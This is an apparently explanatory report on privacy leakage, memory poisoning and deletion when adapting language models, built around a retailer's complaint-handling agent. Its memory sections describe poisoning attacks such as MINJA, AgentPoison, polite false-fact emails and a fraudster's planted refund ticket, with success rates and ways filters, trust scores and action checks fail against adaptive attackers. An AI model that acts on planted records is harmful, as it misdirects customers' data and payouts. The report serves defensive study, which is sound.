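In June 2026, *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* compared how well DP-SGD protects different adaptation methods at the same epsilon. The main base model was Pythia 1B, whose pretraining data is public, so the researchers knew which texts it had seen. They adapted it to two unfamiliar datasets (German Wikipedia and chat conversations with summaries) and to familiar kinds of text such as books, code and Enron emails.

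The training settings were chosen to give the methods similar validation loss (loss on held-out text). At an epsilon of 8, the four methods' losses were within 0.03 of one another on every dataset, so how much each model had learned does not fully explain the differences in leakage.

The attacker trained a "shadow" model in the same way as the target, on another part of the same dataset. The attack compared the two models' losses on a text to judge whether the target had trained on it. These are the average AUCs:

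| Method | Unfamiliar data, no privacy | Unfamiliar, ε = 8 | Unfamiliar, ε = 0.1 | Familiar data, no privacy | Familiar, ε = 8 | Familiar, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| LoRA | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Last layer only | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

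Without differential privacy, the attack was perfect or nearly perfect against every method. An epsilon of 8 reduced the leakage, but much of it remained. LoRA and prefix tuning leaked about equally on unfamiliar data, but prefix tuning leaked far more than LoRA on familiar data.

The paper concludes that data resembling the pretraining set is at greater risk, but in this table that conclusion depends on the prefix tuning results. At an epsilon of 8, the other three methods average 0.74 on data that resembles the pretraining set and 0.76 on data that does not. A weaker attack, which used the public base model in place of a shadow model, did support the conclusion, with an average AUC of 0.55 on similar data and 0.51 on dissimilar data.

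Books that the base model had seen in pretraining leaked about as much as similar books it had not seen, so a company can't assume its data is safe just because it was never on the internet. The Enron emails are probably the closest match to customer complaints. At an epsilon of 8, their AUCs were 0.73 for LoRA, 0.88 for prefix tuning and 0.91 for full fine-tuning.

LoRA's advantage did not carry over to every base model, so the results don't support a general ranking of the methods. On the slightly larger Pythia 1.4B, with familiar data and an epsilon of 8, the average AUC was 0.98 for LoRA, 0.99 for full fine-tuning and 0.68 for prefix tuning. Prefix tuning had a much higher validation loss than LoRA there, so it may have leaked less partly because it had learned less. On OLMo 2 1B, a newer open model, LoRA leaked more than full fine-tuning on unfamiliar data, with an AUC of 0.94 against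 0.80.

Another problem is that nearly all the figures at an epsilon of 0.1 exceed 0.525, the most that the guarantee allows apart from the small δ term. Full fine-tuning on computer code reached 0.80. The paper doesn't explain this. The privacy code may contain a mistake. Members and non-members may also have differed as groups, for example by coming from different books, which would let an attack separate them without detecting any individual record. Either problem could have inflated the figures at an epsilon of 8 as well.

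The shadow attack also assumes that the attacker has enough similar tickets to train a shadow model for the retailer's agent, as a former employee might. Against an attacker with only the public base model, an epsilon of 8 kept the average AUC for every method between 0.50 and 0.58.

### What the protected models learned

The models trained with differential privacy learned little from most of the datasets. At an epsilon of 8, training on the chat summaries lowered the validation loss from 2.75 to about 2.46. On the other five datasets, the loss stayed within 0.04 of the unadapted model's and was often slightly higher, so the company would have put its records at risk for almost no benefit.

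The chat summaries therefore give the most useful comparison. The table shows the AUC and the ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words a generated summary shares with a reference summary.

| Method | AUC, ε = 8 | ROUGE-1, ε = 8 | ROUGE-1, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 0.62 | 35.6 | 43.1 |
| LoRA | 0.69 | 38.4 | 44.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.82 | 38.8 | 44.3 |

LoRA leaked much less than full fine-tuning, and its summaries scored nearly as well. The paper recommends an epsilon below 0.1 for effective protection. But at 0.1, the validation loss on the chat summaries was slightly higher than with no adaptation, and the ROUGE-1 scores fell to between 12 and 21.

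The stricter setting hurt prefix tuning most. On one set of books, its loss at an epsilon of 0.1 was 3.39, compared with 3.01 for the unadapted model and 3.53 for an untrained prefix. The prefix had learned very little that could leak, so its low AUC in that setting is not a reason to choose prefix tuning.

### Is prefix tuning good or bad against extraction?

The benchmark describes prefix tuning as the method most vulnerable to extraction in one place and the least vulnerable in another. Its detailed results suggest the two statements concern different data.

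For the adaptation data, the researchers put a planted string of ten tokens at the start of 1% of the records. They then checked how strongly the adapted model preferred the planted string to 256 similar strings that it had not seen. The measure is exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the planted string)

If the planted string always ranks first, exposure is about 8. If the model has learned nothing about it, the expected value is 1.44. Exposure measures a preference, so a high value doesn't prove that the model would write the string out. These are the averages for strings of random tokens:

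| Method | Unfamiliar data, no privacy | Unfamiliar, ε = 8 | Unfamiliar, ε = 0.1 | Familiar data, no privacy | Familiar, ε = 8 | Familiar, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 6.71 | 1.76 | 1.61 | 7.41 | 1.63 | 1.41 |
| LoRA | 2.59 | 1.60 | 1.58 | 3.03 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Full fine-tuning | 6.33 | 1.60 | 1.59 | 5.98 | 1.56 | 3.74 |
| Last layer only | 3.16 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 2.26 | 1.55 | 1.51 |

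Without differential privacy, exposure was highest for prefix tuning and far lower for LoRA. With differential privacy, nearly every result was close to chance. The exception was full fine-tuning on familiar data, where exposure was higher at the stricter epsilon than at an epsilon of 8. The planted strings in many records drew on the same ten tokens, so a guarantee for one record doesn't rule out the model learning those tokens, but this doesn't explain why the looser setting gave lower exposure.

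To test leakage of pretraining data, the researchers took 505 passages that a larger Pythia model had memorised and counted how many the adapted models still reproduced word for word. With most methods the number often stayed above 460, but with prefix tuning at an epsilon of 0.1 it fell to about 430. This drop slightly helps people whose data was in the pretraining set, but does nothing for the retailer's customers. It may also be a side effect of damage to the model, given how badly these prefixes performed.

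### Auditing private prompts

Choi and colleagues also ran their planted-string test on DP-ICL, with the twenty demonstrations split among ten prompts. The auditor saw the noisy vote counts or the noisy average embedding, which reveal more than the final answer a customer would see.

They converted the auditor's success into an empirical epsilon, the smallest epsilon consistent with the leak they observed:

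empirical ε = max{ln(TPR / FPR), ln((1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR))}

TPR is the true-positive rate and FPR is the false-positive rate, which the researchers fixed at 10%. The ranges below cover four datasets and three models (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4.1).

| Guaranteed ε | Empirical ε |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54–0.87 |
| 2 | 0.91–1.23 |
| 4 | 1.41–1.72 |
| 8 | 1.95–2.16 |
| No noise | 2.18–2.81 |

All the measured values stayed within the guarantee, and they rose as the guaranteed epsilon rose. At an epsilon of 8, the attack showed that one record could change the odds by a factor of about 7 to 9, while the guarantee permits a factor of up to 2,981. On a chat summarisation task, the auditor using Llama was right 59% of the time at an epsilon of 1 and 88% at 8.

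The gap at high epsilons has several causes. Splitting the demonstrations among ten prompts gives some protection even without noise. With a single prompt, the measured leakage came close to the theoretical limit. With the false positive rate fixed at 10%, the first term in the formula also can't exceed 2.3, so large empirical epsilons are hard to reach. An empirical epsilon is only a lower bound, which a better attack could raise.

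Smaller models seemed to leak less. With Llama-3.1-8B, the auditor was right only 50% to 53% of the time at every epsilon. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the model's trouble following the auditor's instructions, so a company that switched to a more capable model could lose that apparent protection.

The protection also made the answers less useful. Report-Noisy-Max gained most of its accuracy at a low epsilon, then levelled off below the accuracy of ordinary prompting. Embedding-Space Aggregation barely improved as epsilon rose, and giving it more demonstrations didn't noticeably help, because it can only choose among answers the model wrote without demonstrations.

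### A memory that keeps growing

None of these guarantees covers an episodic memory that an agent keeps adding to and consulting. Choi and colleagues note that current in-context defences protect the output of a single query, and that research is lacking on repeated queries and on attackers who adapt their questions.

Differential privacy also conflicts with the purpose of an episodic memory, which is useful because one past case can determine the answer to a new one. A small epsilon limits how much any single case can change the answer. Similarity search makes this conflict worse because it bases the answer on only a few cases. If an agent retrieves three tickets, noise large enough to hide the influence of one would also hide the influence of the other two.

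An agent also writes new records based on old ones, so the customer's information may spread from the address ticket to other records. A guarantee that counts each record separately would then understate how much of her data the memory holds.

The retailer could get a differential privacy guarantee for part of what a memory does. Each month it could make synthetic demonstrations from only that month's new tickets, then never use those tickets for this purpose again. Each ticket would use its privacy budget once, however long the system ran and however many questions customers asked. A customer who wrote every month would still lose some privacy with each new set of demonstrations. The agent would learn how the company usually handles late parcels, but it couldn't look up what happened to a particular parcel.

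## Can bad or private records be kept out of memory, or removed later?

The usual argument for leaving the weights frozen is that an operator can read an external record, see where it came from and delete it. The operator can't do this with tuned weights, and has to retrain them or find some way to remove the record's influence.

Deleting a single bad record is enough if nobody has used it yet. But an agent may save a false record because it looks genuine, copy it into summaries and act on it long before anyone reads it. An operator can try to block the record when the agent saves it, when a search retrieves it or when the agent is about to act on it. If these checks fail, the operator has to find the record and everything the agent made from it.

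### MINJA against a memory already in use

Ordinary use gives a memory some protection. MINJA, an attack that plants records through ordinary questions, succeeded 76.8% of the time in its original tests. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues retested it on a health-records agent in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026). The attack was meant to make the agent answer questions about one patient with another patient's data. The researchers tried 50 wordings of a false explanation, each time sending two attack messages and then asking a clean question about the first patient.

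With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory already held six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to 6.67% and 0%. The agent retrieved the three records worded most like the question, and genuine questions about the patient were closer matches than the poisoned ones, which also contained the other patient's number.

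Sending four attack messages instead of two barely helped the attacker, but retrieving more records per search helped more. With ten records per search, the attack's success rate rose to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama. If the memory held only the six genuine records and the four poisoned ones, each search returned all ten.

The retest used one pair of patients and one question, so its exact figures mean little. The protection also depends on genuine records about the same subject, and the retailer has none about the fraudster's made-up product. *MEMSAD* (2026) reports that the MINJA attack became four to seven times weaker as a memory store grew from 200 to 1,000 records, while AgentPoison, which optimises its trigger, did not weaken.

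### A trust score with no good threshold

Sunil and colleagues then tried to keep poisoned records out of memory. A guard model gave each candidate record a trust score from 0 to 1, based on whether the agent's code was safe, correct and relevant to the question. The system lowered the score for suspicious phrases, such as an instruction to use another patient's number, and saved only records with high scores. The researchers tested the filter with 101 poisoned questions.

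With GPT-4o-mini as the guard, the filter rejected all 23 candidates it received, including harmless ones, and scored none above 0.4. The memory contained no poisoned records because it was empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the filter accepted 82 of 151 candidates, each with a perfect score of 1.0, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned.

The researchers recommend calibrating the threshold carefully, but no threshold could have separated the poisoned records from the harmless ones in these runs, because Gemini gave the 54 poisoned records the same score as the 28 harmless ones it accepted. The filter also lowered trust in records as they aged, but at the standard threshold this would not have removed any of the 82. The scores also used the dataset's correct answers, which a working agent wouldn't have.

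A filter that rejects anything surprising would also block honest changes. *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks* (2026) gives the example of a user who moves to a new city and sends a message that contradicts the memory much as an attacker's would. If a filter rejected the new address of the customer in the address ticket, the replacement product could go to her old home.

### Labels that show where a record came from

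An operator can track the source of each record instead of judging its content. In *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026), the memory server gives each record a code computed from the record and a secret key, and the agent ignores any record without a valid code. In 15 scenarios about company policy, this cut the success rate of records that an attacker wrote directly into the database from 93–100% to zero. It gave no protection against a legitimate user who planted a record by talking to the agent, because the server gave that record a valid code too. The refund ticket came in through the complaint form, so it would also have a valid code.

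A label that names the original source is more informative, but the agent can lose the label when summarising. *MemLineage* (2026) tests an agent that reads an outside supplier's document, saves a summary under the user's name and retrieves only the summary in a later session. If the summary keeps the label "external", a rule can stop the agent from sending an email based on that summary.

The retailer could also have an employee approve records before the agent uses them. Reading every ticket would cancel out much of the saving from having an agent, so approval makes most sense for records that could lead the agent to pay out money. The reviewer could still miss fraud, as did the employee who granted the fraudulent refund.

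### The July 2026 study of emails and calendar invites

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) combined source labels with scoring. The attacker sends an office assistant an email or calendar invite with false information, such as a colleague's changed address. Across five memory designs and four models, the agents saved about 98% of these attacks, and about 60% later changed the agent's behaviour.

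Filters for prompt injection were a poor defence. One trained detector caught none of the attacks. ChatGPT, when prompted to look for injected instructions, caught 85% of the attacks that gave orders but only 6% of those that politely stated false facts. Dash and colleagues found the same weakness in MPBench and conclude that the defence belongs at the point where the agent writes to memory.

Torres and colleagues tried three policies for that point. The loosest asks a model whether the record will be useful. The middle one has a model score the record's origin o, trustworthiness r, type t and usefulness u, and then applies a formula:

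save if 0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 and t(1 − o) < 0.6

An instruction (t = 1) emailed by an unknown sender (o = 0.2) scores 0.8 on the second test, so the agent discards it. But a plain fact has t = 0, so it passes the second test whoever sent it. If the model rates it essential (u = 1), it also passes the first test with a score of 0.6, even if the model rates it completely untrustworthy (r = 0). This helps explain why the middle policy let most of the polite attacks through. On GPT-5.4-mini, its best result was to save 71% of them.

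The strictest policy uses a seven-point checklist and a second model that looks for signs of tampering with the first. It let in an average of 15% of the polite attacks on three of the models, but 77% on Llama 3.1 8B, which had trouble with the checklist. An additional screen checks each record again at retrieval and drops instructions, unverifiable claims from outsiders and anything that contradicts trusted records. With both in place, fewer than 12% of attacks changed the agent's behaviour on the three stronger models, and 20% did on Llama.

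In tests on a simulated working week, filtering records reduced performance only slightly. Scores for matching the reference answers fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on most models, and the agents chose the right tool about as often as before. Llama did worse because it also rejected many genuine records.

These results come from tests in which the attackers didn't know about the defence, and the researchers chose the formula's weights by intuition. Pulipaka and colleagues tested adaptive attackers in their sleeper-poisoning experiments. Optimised instructions to the assistant had cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 saved false memories to 6.2%, but adapted attacks raised it to 64.6%. On DeepSeek V4, the rate rose from 0.4% to 21.8%.

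### Ageing out and outvoting

Many memory systems gradually reduce the weight of old or rarely used records. This is a weak defence against poison, because a fraudster can submit a fresh ticket every month. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) warns that such rules may also discard rarely used records that the agent occasionally needs. Reducing a record's weight does not satisfy a request for deletion either, since a search can still find the record, as *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out.

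Comparing several records is better because an operator can prove a limit on the influence of poisoned ones. Sharma describes an earlier method, RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved documents into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and then combines the answers. If five groups vote and only two contain poison, the poisoned groups can't form a majority. The guarantee fails once an attacker has planted a record in most of the groups, which is easier in a memory that keeps accepting new records.

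Sharma's own method uses random samples instead. It retrieves 20 signed records, draws five of them at random, and has the model answer from those five. It does this five times and takes a majority vote. If t of the 20 records are poisoned, the chance that a sample contains at least one of them is

q = 1 − C(20 − t, 5) / C(20, 5)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The attacker needs at least three contaminated samples, so

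P(success) ≤ Σ C(5, i) qⁱ (1 − q)⁵⁻ⁱ, for i from 3 to 5

One poisoned record gives q = 0.25 and a limit of 10.4%. In 450 trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. The limit rises to 40.2% for two poisoned records and 68.4% for three, so it offers little protection against a fraudster with several similar tickets.

The system has to count answers by meaning, because a poisoned record produces much the same sentence every time, while other answers vary in wording. On one set of 15 tests, the attacker won 93% of the time when the system counted identical texts and 13% when it counted by meaning. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the answers and labelled each one correct, malicious or neither. A working agent has no list of malicious answers to check against, so it would have to group similar answers without being told which group to trust.

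Voting also weakens genuine records. If only one of the 20 records contains the answer to a customer's question, it reaches a majority of the samples only about 10% of the time, by the same arithmetic that limits poisoned records. In Sharma's tests, accuracy on clean questions fell only from 90% to 85%, so most of those answers probably didn't depend on one record. However, episodic memory is most useful for questions whose answers do depend on one record.

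A related defence has the model answer once with the memory and once without, and discards the first answer if the two disagree. In Sharma's version, only 3.8% of attacks succeeded. But the questions were about the policies of an invented company, which the model couldn't know without its memory, so the check would probably discard many correct answers as well.

### Checking the action against the request

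The last chance to stop a poisoned record is just before the agent uses a tool. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small separate model that keeps notes on the user's request and any warning signs, then uses them to approve or reject each action. The notes matter because an attack can consist of steps that each look harmless, such as finding a file, looking up a contact and sending an email.

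Against such chains of steps, the defence cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8.3%, and the agent still completed 94.4% of harmless tasks. The defence also stopped every attempt in a test of repeated prompt injection. Both results depended on training the checking model. Without training, it rejected everything in the first test, including harmless tasks.

The study did not cover memory poisoning, but one of its results suggests why it would be hard to stop this way. When attackers could read the notes and use a strong coding agent to rewrite their requests, their success rate rose to 25%. They succeeded by giving an innocent explanation that nothing in the session contradicted. A false memory does much the same, because it gives the agent a reason from outside the session.

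A further problem in the refund case is that the agent's action matches the user's request, since the fraudster is the user asking for the refund. A fixed rule in the refund tool, such as requiring a valid order number and capping the amount, would work better because it doesn't depend on the memory. In tests on the *MemPoison* benchmark, no single type of defence was enough at every stage, so an operator needs several.

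### What deletion has to reach

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) lists where a deleted message can survive. The agent may have copied its content into summaries, profiles and extracted facts. The database may keep the deleted row on disk until something overwrites it, the search index may hide the embedding without erasing it, and backups made before the deletion still contain the message. In one version of Mem0, the delete command wrote the old text into a history table.

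Researchers planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations and had a 7-billion-parameter model write the agent's memory. After ordinary deletion of the original messages, someone with all the files and current encryption keys could recover 70 of the secrets. Encrypting each record with its own key and destroying the deleted message's key still left 67 recoverable, because the agent had copied them into other records.

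Their solution is to make each record's key depend on the keys of its sources:

k(d) = H(k(p₁), …, k(pₘ), s(d))

Here p₁ to pₘ are all the records the model saw when it wrote record d, s(d) is a secret value for that record, and H is a function that mixes them into a key. Destroying one message's secret value makes every record that came from that message unreadable, including copies in backups, and nobody has to find them. With this method, the attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets.

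The price is that a summary disappears even if it only happened to be written with the deleted message in view. If the operator deletes a random share p of the messages, a record that drew on f messages survives with probability of about

(1 − p)^f

The fraudster's 50 tickets are 1% of the 5,000. A lesson based on 100 tickets would have a 63% chance of being deleted with them, and one based on four tickets a 4% chance. The experiments showed a similar pattern. Deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of derived records when the model summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. Using shorter extracts did not make the agent's answers worse. An operator can also have the model rewrite the lost summaries from the remaining messages, which restored most of the lost quality in the experiments.

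Other memory systems mostly don't follow these links. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them and found that 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected records remained in use after a source was deleted, corrected or replaced. Its remedy withdraws everything derived from the source before trying to rebuild any of it. This reduces the figure to zero by design, provided the system has recorded every link. Trained adapters may also need repair, according to the paper. A soft prompt that the retailer trained on the record would need it for the same reason.

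Keeping a full history helps with poisoning but conflicts with privacy. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that never overwrites old versions, so an auditor can see how the memory changed and an operator can restore an earlier state. But that history would also keep the address the customer asked the retailer to delete.

### Asking an agent to forget

Users will often ask the agent itself to forget something, and current agents are bad at it. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on 135 such requests. To pass a request, a system had to forget the right information, resist five ways of extracting it, keep unrelated facts and still be able to learn similar facts. No system passed more than 1.5% of the requests, and most passed none.

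Most systems never deleted information when asked to forget it. A simple store saved "please forget my address" as another message. Other systems replaced an old value with a new one but still revealed the old value when asked. One deleted facts that nobody had asked it to forget, including a street address. An operator who deletes records directly from the database avoids these failures, but still has to find the copies of those records.

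Some secrets survive even when no copy does. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, wrote 456 secrets into long conversations along with everyday messages that together implied them. If D is the set of messages that state a secret, and each set S in a collection 𝒮 is a smallest group of other messages that implies it, then deleting the messages X removes the secret only if

D ⊆ X, and X contains at least one message from every S in 𝒮

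After the researchers deleted the messages that stated a secret, a model given the surviving evidence could still work out the secret 85% to 99% of the time. They then deleted ten more messages, which a model chose from twenty found by a search, and the rate fell to between 39% and 76%. Ten deletions would have been enough to remove all the evidence, but the search often failed to find it. The agents themselves answered far fewer questions correctly, so an operator who tested deletion only by asking the agent would have overestimated how well it worked.

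The researchers deliberately scattered this evidence, so ordinary conversations may contain less of it. But the customer's address could remain recoverable in a similar way if she had also mentioned her nearest station, a closed road and the shop across the street.

### Removing a record from tuned weights

The only sure way to remove a ticket's influence from tuned weights is to start again from the base model and train on the other tickets. The retailer can reduce the amount of retraining by dividing its tickets into, say, ten groups, training a separate model or adapter on each, and combining their answers (called SISA training). Deleting one ticket then means retraining on only 500 of the 5,000. SISA helps much less with the fraudster's 50 tickets. If they are spread at random, the chance that a given group contains none is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the retailer would almost certainly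 have to retrain nearly all ten models. Combining ten written replies is also harder than counting votes for a label.

Approximate unlearning skips the retraining and changes the existing weights instead. A simple version keeps the loss low on the tickets to keep and pushes it up on those to forget:

minimise over θ: Σ_keep −log P_θ(y | x) + λ Σ_forget log P_θ(y | x)

The procedure makes the model less likely to give the old reply, and λ sets how strongly it does so. But there is no guarantee that the resulting weights match those of a model that never saw the ticket.

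Companies often round a model's weights to 4 bits to save memory, and this can undo unlearning because the change to each weight may be too small to survive. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates changes of about 0.000001 per weight for an 8-billion-weight Llama model, while neighbouring 4-bit values are about 0.00084 apart. If the weights are evenly spread between those values, only about one in 840 would round differently after unlearning. In the study's tests, forgotten knowledge returned with every method that made such small changes. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that more than 80% of forgotten knowledge came back in some settings.

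Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, found that unlearning survived rounding better when they concentrated it in LoRA matrices, where the changes are larger. But LoRA was not enough when Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven unlearning methods with it on an 8-billion-weight Llama model and rounded the adapters as well. Rounding to 8 bits did no harm, but at 4 bits, forgotten content returned in models that had passed checks at 16 bits. No method combined thorough forgetting, good performance and resistance to rounding. Both studies concern knowledge rather than backdoors, so they don't show whether a forgotten refund rule would also return after rounding.

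### Deleting the refund ticket

Suppose the retailer discovers the fraud and wants to remove the refund ticket. Under every method, it can easily find the original by searching its archive for the made-up product name, but what it has to do next depends on the method.

| Method | What the retailer does | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Trains again from the base model on the other tickets and replaces the whole model | Old copies of the model |
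| LoRA | Trains new small matrices, after restoring the original weights if it had merged the old ones | Old adapter files and merged models |
| Soft prompt | Trains new vectors from a fresh start | Old prompt files |
| Demonstrations | Deletes the ticket from the prompt | Logs of past prompts, including the model host's |
| Episodic memory | Deletes the record and everything the agent wrote after reading it | Summaries with no recorded source, backups and deleted rows on disk |

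The retailer needs to retrain the soft prompt from scratch because further training on clean tickets, which never mention the product, may leave the old link in place. With LoRA or a soft prompt, the retailer can at least switch off the small file immediately and run the base model alone while it trains a replacement.

Demonstrations are the easiest to clean, and an episodic memory can be almost as easy if the agent has only stored the ticket. If the agent has also granted refunds because of it, it may have recorded each of those cases as a success, possibly without the product name. The retailer then needs a log of which records the agent read before it wrote each new one. Without that log, the retailer could restore a snapshot from before the fraud, but the agent would lose everything it had learned from honest customers since then.

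*MemTX* (2026) works through a case in which an agent wrongly records that a customer qualifies for a refund. The system withdraws the record, sets aside the customer profile that the agent derived from it and rebuilds the profile from the remaining records. It can't repair information whose source it didn't track. If the agent has already paid the refund, the system can only flag the payment for someone to deal with.

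## What does leaving the weights alone cost in performance, money and safe behaviour?

A retailer can delete a bad record from a frozen agent's memory without retraining anything, but this is of little use if the agent handles complaints badly, costs too much to run, or refuses fewer harmful requests as its memory grows. Few experiments on these points compare frozen and tuned versions of the same model, so the differences they report often have more than one cause.

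### What agents gain from stored cases

*Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent built from two frozen models. GPT-4.1 plans the work, and o4-mini carries out each step with web search and other tools. The agent's episodic memory stores past tasks, each with its plan and whether the plan succeeded. The planner typically receives four of these cases at a time.

One version of the agent picks cases by similarity. Another trains a small separate network Q to estimate how likely a stored case c is to help with a new task s:

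minimise over φ: −r log Q_φ(s, c) − (1 − r) log(1 − Q_φ(s, c))

Here φ stands for the small network's weights, and r is 1 if the agent succeeded using that case and 0 if it failed. Training changes which cases the planner sees and leaves the language model unchanged.

The table shows how the agent scored with and without the case memory. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers against reference answers.

| Questions | Planning and tools only | With case memory |
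|---|---|---|
| Web research (seven datasets) | 72.2 | 80.4 |
| Short factual questions | 89.7 | 95.0 |
| Expert academic questions | 17.4 | 24.4 |

The memory also helped with unfamiliar kinds of question. When the stored cases came from four of the web-research datasets, scores on the other three rose by 4.7 to 9.6 points.

Zhou and colleagues report that Memento scored 80.4 on the web-research questions, while DeepResearcher, an agent with trained weights, scored 60.5. But DeepResearcher ran on a weaker model, a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights. Memento scored 72.2 without its case memory, so about 12 points of its 20-point lead came from its stronger models, its planning and its tools.

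Another experiment suggests that the memory contributes less. Over five passes through the web-research questions, the agent's accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.4% with the trained case picker, and from 78.7% to 84.5% without any case memory. By the fifth pass, the memory was adding only about one percentage point.

Memento's best-known result is 87.9% on the validation questions of the GAIA benchmark, but this counts a question as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, and the agent built its memory by working through those same questions. The same pair of models solved 70.9% with a single attempt.

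*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores general lessons instead of whole cases. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded, then records strategies that worked or mistakes to avoid. The agent adds the relevant lessons to its instructions for later tasks. The researchers tested the method on WebArena, a set of tasks on shopping, forum and other websites, and on SWE-Bench Verified, in which agents fix problems in software.

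| Test and base model | Success, no memory | Success, ReasoningBank | Average steps, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% | 9.7 / 8.3 |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% | 8.8 / 7.4 |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% | 8.0 / 7.3 |
| SWE-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% | 30.3 / 27.5 |
| SWE-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% | 21.1 / 19.8 |

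Learning from failures accounted for part of the gain. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 46.5% of the time with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from failures too. An older method that stores successful routines fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when the researchers added failures.

The judge was right about only 72.7% of the shopping attempts, but this made surprisingly little difference. The agent's success rates were similar when the researchers simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%. Those simulated mistakes were random, though, whereas a fraudster would cause mistakes that all push the agent in the same direction.

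### Where tuning is more accurate

Neither study fine-tuned its own base models, so the gains don't show what the retailer would give up by leaving the weights alone. *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues, 2024) compares prompting and LoRA on the same model, Vicuna 7B, with differential privacy at an epsilon of 8 for both. For the first four tasks, the prompting method had the model write and improve its own prompt. For the others, it used public texts as demonstrations, with answers generated under the privacy guarantee.

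| Task | Private prompt, frozen weights | Private LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 89.5% | 94.8% |
| Sorting questions by type | 65.3% | 97.3% |
| Judging the sentiment of short phrases | 80.7% | 87.8% |
| Recognising reports of disasters | 65.6% | 81.3% |
| Finding a film director's name | 74.1% | 95.0% |
| Finding a film's genre | 41.7% | 74.4% |
| Summarising chats (ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score) | 32.8 | 40.2 |

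LoRA scored highest on every task, but freezing the weights does not explain the whole gap. The privacy methods differ, and a prompt can fit only a few of the thousands of examples that LoRA can use. The scoring also penalized some reasonable answers, such as "sci-fi" where the reference was "sci fi".

Ordinary prompting, without privacy protection, did better. On film reviews, GPT-3 Davinci reached 94.7% with ordinary demonstrations, compared with 93.6% for private LoRA on RoBERTa-Large, a model about 500 times smaller. But on classifying questions by type, the small tuned model scored 93.9% and GPT-3 Davinci 79.1%.

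Trained prefixes gave mixed results. On RoBERTa-Large, a private prefix classified the sentiment of short phrases no better than chance, while LoRA reached 87.7%. For chat summaries on BART-Large, the researchers used a much larger prefix, with about a tenth as many trained parameters as the model had weights. It scored 37.4, close to LoRA's 39.1.

The retailer has the strongest case for tuning on a narrow job that it does thousands of times, such as sorting complaints by type. The stored lessons in *ReasoningBank* suit varied tasks, where a useful experience may come from a single case. The comparison by Hanke and colleagues does not cover such work, because each of its tasks takes one answer rather than a series of actions.

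### What privacy cost in 2024

Hanke and colleagues also calculated what the methods cost at May 2024 rates. On film reviews, GPT-4 Turbo with DP-ICL, in which many differently prompted copies of the model vote on each answer, was 95.9% accurate and cost $138 per 10,000 queries. Llama 3 8B with private LoRA was 96.0% accurate and cost $27.60 to train, plus $0.78 per 10,000 queries to run. Tuning was therefore cheaper overall after about 2,000 queries.

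Summaries show where the money went. A chat averaged 141 tokens and its summary 26. Each prompt held one demonstration as well as the new chat, or about 333 tokens with the answer. With 100 prompts per query, and GPT-3 Davinci at $2 per million tokens, the cost of 10,000 summaries was

10,000 × 100 × 333 × $2 / 1,000,000 ≈ $666

A single prompt with one demonstration would have cost about $6.66, so nearly all of the bill came from voting rather than from using a frozen model. On GPT-4 Turbo, the same 10,000 private summaries cost $3,419. BART-Large with private LoRA cost under $4 for training and queries together, and its summaries scored higher. Part of that advantage came from the scoring method, which penalised the summaries GPT-4 Turbo sometimes wrote that were accurate but longer than the reference.

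The price gap was much smaller when the operator used up the privacy budget once, before opening the system to users. PromptPATE does this by producing one reusable prompt. With Claude 2.1, the prompt cost $48.24 to prepare and $5.36 to use on every 10,000 film reviews, with 95.7% accuracy.

Price changes since 2024 could therefore alter the conclusion about cost for some methods. DP-ICL on GPT-4 Turbo would match the tuned Llama's query cost only if the provider's price fell about 177-fold relative to GPU rental prices. PromptPATE on Claude would need only a sevenfold fall.

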